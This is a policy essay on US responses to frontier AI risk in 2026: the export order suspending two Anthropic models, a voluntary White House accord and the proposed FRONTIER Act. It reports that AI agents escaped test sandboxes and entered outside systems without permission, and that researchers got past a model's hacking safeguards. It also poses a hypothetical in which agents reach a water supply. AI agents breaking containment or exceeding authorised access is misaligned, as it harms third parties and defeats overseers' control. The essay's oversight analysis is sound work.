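The agencies could start testing earlier without a new order from Trump. The existing order already lets developers ask about models "under development", but officials later asked for versions close to launch. They could instead invite a company to submit a model when its staff begin using it for their own work, then test it again before release. Developers would have to agree, and CAISI or the NSA would need enough people to test each model twice.

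## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 2, 2026, President Trump created a voluntary review that gave officials no power to stop a model's release. Ten days later, his administration used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, because Congress had never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

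Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

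Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) includes two differing accounts of Friday, June 12. An administration official said the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it.

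At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American citizens could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

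On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the whole order on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

### What an "is informed" letter does

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through public rules that apply to every exporter of an item. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used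 such letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers. Broader public restrictions often follow these letters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send these letters without public notice because its regulation allows it to inform a company "individually by specific notice". The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comments that normally precede a new rule. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler also told a House committee in July that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review license applications, do not have to approve the letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

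Secrecy can be useful when the government wants to block a sale to a Chinese military supplier, because a public notice might prompt the buyer to look for another source. It was less useful in Anthropic's case, because users worldwide noticed the shutdown within hours.

Lutnick cited a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

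Both grounds fit the order poorly. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation this broadly, although it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

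### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a Canadian engineer in Ohio on a work visa asks Fable 5 to check some software. The model runs in an American data center and sends back text, but the engineer never receives its weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The legal question is whether Anthropic releases any controlled technology by sending that text.

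BIS's past practice suggests that export controls do not cover remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

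Commerce has a better argument if it focuses on what the model writes. Export regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. But most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

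Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the deemed export rule does not cover object code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer a release of the model.

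Lawyers have disagreed about how far the order stretched the law. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of thing they are meant to control. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible before the letter was public, while the Harvard essay, which analyzes the letter's text, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

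The order was easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

### The evidence for the order

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not explain what they might do with them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote on social media that a trusted partner had found a bypass serious enough to make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

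On the day of the order, before Sacks posted his account, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same attack demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

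Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence published. If older models could give an attacker the same help, taking Fable 5 offline did little to protect anyone from the flaws in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. A narrow bypass could also have been a warning, because Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually unlock many of the model's hacking abilities.

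The government had also examined Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved it. If so, they changed their minds within three days. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks, and said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

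The government never published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, Amazon's report, or the letter itself, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. It also never disclosed how it defined an unacceptable risk, why it left similar models alone, or exactly what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

These gaps make it difficult to rule out retaliation. In February, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But that same month, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This suggests that officials had a wider concern about hacking, although the restriction on OpenAI was milder because no one lost a product they were already using.

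### Negotiation instead of appeal

Lutnick explained in his letter how Anthropic could apply for a license, but the military intelligence regulation requires officials to presume that they will refuse one. Going to court was also unattractive because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. A challenger therefore generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

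Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to strike down the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

Anthropic negotiated instead, which was a faster way to get its models back. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for tests and research. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26, he cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time.

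These promises may well make future models safer. But a company losing revenue every day will agree to things it might otherwise refuse, and nobody outside the talks can tell which promises the government demanded.

### What the shutdown did to users

Anthropic said Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. These users had no warning, so companies that had built the model into their software had to find a replacement on a Friday night. Anthropic's older models still worked, which limited the damage.

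The loss of Mythos 5 is harder to defend. Amazon's bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, whereas the organizations using Mythos 5 had received a version with fewer safeguards so that they could find flaws in important systems. They lost access for two weeks, and those not on Lutnick's list lost it for longer. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them.

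Some effects lasted beyond June. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. In October, Anthropic warned potential investors that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other countries' technology, even if it is worse.

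### Are existing powers enough?

The case for relying on existing law is that it worked quickly. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, nobody could use Fable 5, and within three weeks Anthropic had a new safeguard. When a member of Congress questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review. BIS could also make its approach more predictable without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing category for newly controlled items to publish the technical characteristics that concern it.

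That would not fix the main weakness: export law depends on a user's nationality, but an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have blocked foreigners and legally left Fable 5 online for every American, even though the bypass still worked. The order led to a full shutdown only because Anthropic lacked the technology to do this, and another developer may have it.

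Export controls are also poorly suited to open-weight models. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that these models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public.

In its statement on the order, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power, with outside assessments of the risk and protection against political favoritism. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also thought the episode strengthened the case for Congress to act.

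A statute could also offer milder remedies. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government resorts to blunt tools because it has no standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate way to respond to them. With Fable 5, officials could have ordered Anthropic to block the disputed kind of request within a few days, and shut the model down only if that failed.

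A law could let officials stop a model at once and then give them, say, five days to show the developer their evidence and justify the order to a judge. Supporters of the existing powers might object that hearings and written findings take time and that a real attack could happen first, but under such a law those steps would come after the model was stopped. Congress is considering a purpose-built emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. The June order shows that the government can already act quickly against a company like Anthropic, so the stronger reason for a statute is to make officials prove that they were right.

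## The White House accord of September 2026

Three months after the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models offline, it turned to a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a commitment to internal controls and outside checks. "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general, because Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

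*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch. Both companies build their own models and rent computing power to other developers, so their absence from the accord leaves a sizable gap.

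### The incidents of summer 2026

Over the summer, three of the six companies disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Techdirt, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. In August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose such an incident, Nolan reported.

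News reports often described these agents as going rogue. Mike Masnick of Techdirt disagreed, arguing that they had done what they were asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. If Masnick is right, developers need not only to build stronger sandboxes but also to set better limits on what agents may do during a test.

Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had set up a safety committee on its board in 2024, but this was not enough to prevent the break-in.

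### What the four layers would do

The accord is about a page long, plus a page of signatures. The companies agreed to four layers of control, and Mascellino describes each. Suppose Northfield, the hypothetical developer of Heron, is testing another new model when the model finds a hole in its sandbox and connects to the internet.

The first layer is internal controls. During training and after release, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It should also ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Northfield's software should detect the connection, cut it off and record what the model did.

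The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets any problems fixed. At Northfield, the team might find that the alarm took six hours to go off. It would have to get the alarm repaired even if the model had done no damage in that time.

The third layer is an external auditor or evaluator, who might read the records of the escape, examine a sample of other tests and try to set off the alarm. But the auditor's task is to judge the controls, not the model. If the repaired alarm catches every later attempt, the auditor could truthfully report that Northfield's controls work, even though the model keeps trying to get out.

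The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes what they find. A board can usually order a chief executive to delay a release, but the committee's independence has limits. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

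Under the accord, no test result automatically stops a model. Northfield has promised to fix problems, but it decides whether to pause training while it fixes them and how much of a fix is enough.

The four layers still cover two dangers that the June 2026 review misses: biological and chemical risks, and incidents during a company's own testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The task force and its deadlines

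Trump said at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Super Intelligence Force, the task force he announced on October 4, consists of government officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton has experience with corporate audits because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020.

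The accord had no dates. On December 3, after a meeting between the task force and the six companies, the White House published the deadlines that Stan lists. The companies still make most of the important choices.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, budget and powers |
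| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which firm to hire and what it examines |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls to build and how soon |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What to do about a bad report |

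The companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. An auditor that starts in December could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

The task force's 120 days run out at about the same time, around February 1. The auditors have no deadline, so the task force will probably have to decide how the government should handle AI before any of them has finished.

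### Who counts as an auditor?

The companies agreed to independent assessments without settling who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls. Another might exclude its most serious risks from the audit, and customers shown the favorable report might mistake it for approval of the whole system.

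Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. Her examples are still realistic, because nothing in the published commitments would prevent either one. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work begins, defined criteria and independent review of each auditor's work.

Qualified auditors may be hard to find because the work requires two kinds of expertise, and few firms are likely to be strong in both. Desai explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's management and evidence.

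The AICPA, the main association of American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a joint service that combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This could suit a company that sells a customer service agent, but an auditor at a frontier developer would also need access to unreleased models and the records of training runs.

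The deadlines require each company to announce a roadmap, but not to publish its auditor's findings. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring an auditor. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding".

### A start or a substitute?

The best argument for the accord is speed. Six companies accepted outside audits in one day and then agreed to hire the auditors within about three months. Illinois will not require such audits until 2028. The Trump administration also prefers this approach in principle. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

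A voluntary system is also easier to change, which matters because nobody yet knows which controls will reliably contain an AI agent. A company can rewrite an internal standard in a week, while Congress might take years to amend a law.

The accord could also lead to legislation. The signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. If the audits go well, lawmakers can learn roughly what they cost and which kinds of problems they find, but only if companies share the results, which they have not promised to do.

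Supporters of the accord disagree about how much it has achieved. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Critics object that the companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. Public companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors have to follow detailed standards and submit to inspections. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by calling for outside auditors, but much of its wording is just as vague.

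The government may not supervise the companies strictly either. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, while his administration was under pressure over AI safety and data centers. OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Both the president and the companies would have a reason not to announce that the accord had failed.

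### Could anyone punish a broken promise?

The FTC could treat a broken safety promise as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking privacy promises to its users. The settlement included no fine, but it placed the company under an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A signatory that broke its safety promises would probably also face a serious penalty only for a second offense.

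The FTC's case would depend on which promise the company broke. If Northfield told customers in January that it had hired an outside auditor and it had not, the FTC could easily prove the statement false. It would be much harder to show that Northfield's controls were not "robust", the word the signers used. Northfield could also argue that it made its promise to the president, not to consumers, unless it repeated the promise in its advertising.

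The FTC might also be reluctant to bring the case. The accord is the president's project, and under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force.

Securities law lets investors sue without waiting for a federal agency. A company commits fraud if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that matters to investors and affects a decision to buy or sell its shares. Investors who sue over a broken promise would generally have to show that the company never meant to keep it or already knew that it could not. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "we take safety seriously".

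False statements of fact are riskier for companies. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The rules are stricter for an initial public offering. If the company's registration statement contains an important falsehood, investors can often recover losses from the company without proving intent to deceive.

Anthropic has warned potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. This warning makes it harder for an investor to complain later about the danger in general, but it would not protect Anthropic if the company falsely stated that an auditor had approved its controls.

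The board committees could create another legal risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. If a committee at one of them deliberately ignored an auditor's warning, the warning would give shareholders written evidence of what the directors knew. The shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, which is difficult, and any damages would normally go to the company instead of to the people its model harmed.

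These laws punish dishonesty or neglect toward customers and investors. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent has a different complaint, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, may not help because it was written for people who break into computers on purpose. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that AI agents are testing the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

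In August 2026 a federal appeals court concluded that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person is the one "accessing" it under hacking law. Techdirt pointed out that it is hard to determine which person. The researchers who started a test may never have intended the agent to leave its sandbox. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether to rely on hacking law, the FTC or a new statute. For now, a company's promise to prevent unintended hacking covers some incidents that prosecutors might be unable to punish.

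### Can competitors cooperate on safety?

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, as Mascellino reported. Competitors who make agreements about how they do business risk violating the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels. It bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone whose business or property is harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

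Some of the companies' leaders had already publicly called for caution. Earlier in September, Amodei called on leading firms to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Chatbot subscribers could sue, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down.

The subscribers would probably struggle to prove an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs cannot rely only on the fact that competitors acted alike. The companies here may not even have acted alike, since several leaders called for caution while their companies kept competing. On the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled a large set of new products.

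An actual agreement to delay new models would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, even though their professional society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court did not accept safety as an excuse for eliminating competition, and judges might view a joint pause by frontier developers similarly.

Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards because these often help customers, but companies can abuse them. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting with their supporters to keep plastic pipe out of a national safety code, and the Supreme Court let a verdict against one of them stand. A safety standard that only the six signatories could afford to meet might also raise suspicion that it was meant to exclude competitors.

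Trump's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that oil companies could fix prices because federal officials had known of and encouraged their plan. Congress has to authorize an exemption, as it did in the Defense Production Act. Under that law, companies that join a formally approved voluntary agreement for national defense can cite the agreement as a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it, the AI companies would need to follow the law's rules on government approval and supervision.

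Whether the companies need an exemption depends on what they want to do together. Guidance from regulators would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn one another about an escaped agent. They could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favorable answer would not stop customers from suing, but such cooperation is fairly easy to defend because it does not limit what anyone can sell.

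A joint delay is different because it would restrict what customers can buy, and guidance could not make an unlawful agreement legal. Companies that wanted to pause together would need a statutory exemption. Alternatively, a law could require every developer to wait, so they would not need to agree with one another.

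## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private verifiers and emergency orders

The companies that signed the September accord choose their own auditors and face no penalty for ignoring them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, would require outside checks of frontier developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that threatened a catastrophe. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

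### From the June draft to the July bill

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the later bill.

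Seven weeks later, on July 23, the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Four colleagues joined them, bringing the group to three Republicans and three Democrats. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of their test environment. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, as saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

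The sponsors changed a good deal between the draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum analyzed in detail, and the bill.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Large frontier developers | Only very large frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
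| State laws it would override | Those that specifically regulate AI model development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| How long the override lasts | Three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Power to suspend a model | No | Yes |

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and it must pass both thresholds to reach a higher tier.

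| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties that start at this tier | A public report on each new model; incident reports | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; regular reports on risks from internal use; registration | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

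The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Obernolte and Trahan added cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon that count. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion.

Developers would have to report far more incidents than under the state laws, which count a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. Under the bill, they would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, as well as any theft of its weights. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control". If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

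### Compliance and adequacy

The bill would require large developers to have an outside auditor determine whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

Suppose Northfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has promised in its framework to test every model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to hold back any model that scores above 80 percent. An auditor would check that Northfield ran each test and held back the models that scored above the limit, while an IVO would assess whether 80 percent is the right limit. If a model that scores 60 percent can already guide a terrorist through the difficult steps, Northfield could fail the IVO's assessment even if it passed every audit.

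The auditor needs relevant expertise but no federal license. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

California lets each company decide how strict its framework will be. The FRONTIER Act would limit that freedom by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Even a compliance audit could then mean more than it does under the state laws, but only if those requirements are demanding.

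### How a verifier would get a license, and lose it

To become an IVO, a firm would have to give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers fix problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

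The IVO would then have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report on whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would also cover models used only by the developer's own staff.

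The developer and the Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The public would get a redacted copy. If the IVO later learned something that made an earlier favorable finding wrong, it would have a week to report it.

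An IVO would lose its license if it misled the government about its plan, seriously failed to follow that plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

That exception gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing, because a clear warning protects its license. It could also lead a cautious IVO to list every conceivable flaw, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

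A developer that disagreed with its IVO could often ignore it. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, answer its reports or publish them, but not for leaving a model inadequately protected. The Under Secretary's rules might close this gap, because they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears in a passage about licensing, so it may refer to IVOs rather than developers.

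### Emergency orders

The government's strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could stop a model's training, release or internal use. It could also be narrow, for example blocking one type of request until the developer has a working safeguard. The June order against Anthropic could not be this precise, because export law restricts access based on a user's nationality.

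The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts.

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written statement of the facts and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal, for up to 90 more days, would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to lift any order once the developer had met its conditions or the danger had passed.

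A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The developer would see all the information behind the order. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate. The Secretary could also choose a hearing officer to run the hearing.

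Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order would normally stay in force while the case was pending. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges applying the "arbitrary" or "capricious" standard usually ask whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, rather than whether they would have made the same decision.

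The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present long before a catastrophe is near, so a Secretary could argue that the power covers any model that already poses a catastrophic risk. A judge might reject that reading because it makes "imminent" almost redundant. If Congress wants the power only for urgent cases, it could require the harm itself to be close.

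The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to keep officials from avoiding the hearing and written findings. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law in June, he cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain Anthropic's models. A future Secretary could do the same, and the developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

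### From an escape to an order

Over the past 36 months, Northfield has earned $6 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development, so it is a very large frontier developer. It is testing Egret, an unreleased model. On day 0, its engineers discover that Egret's agents have left their test environment and entered the control system of a city's water supply. The engineers cut the connection before anyone is hurt, but they do not know how the agents got out.

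Northfield has lost control of a model and must report this by day 3. Its managers argue about whether the incident qualifies and send the report on day 8, five days late. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so Northfield could owe up to $5 million.

On day 10, Northfield's IVO concludes that Egret's agents could escape again and poison the city's water, and that this is an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. On day 14, the Secretary issues a provisional order that stops Northfield from using Egret until it repairs the test environment.

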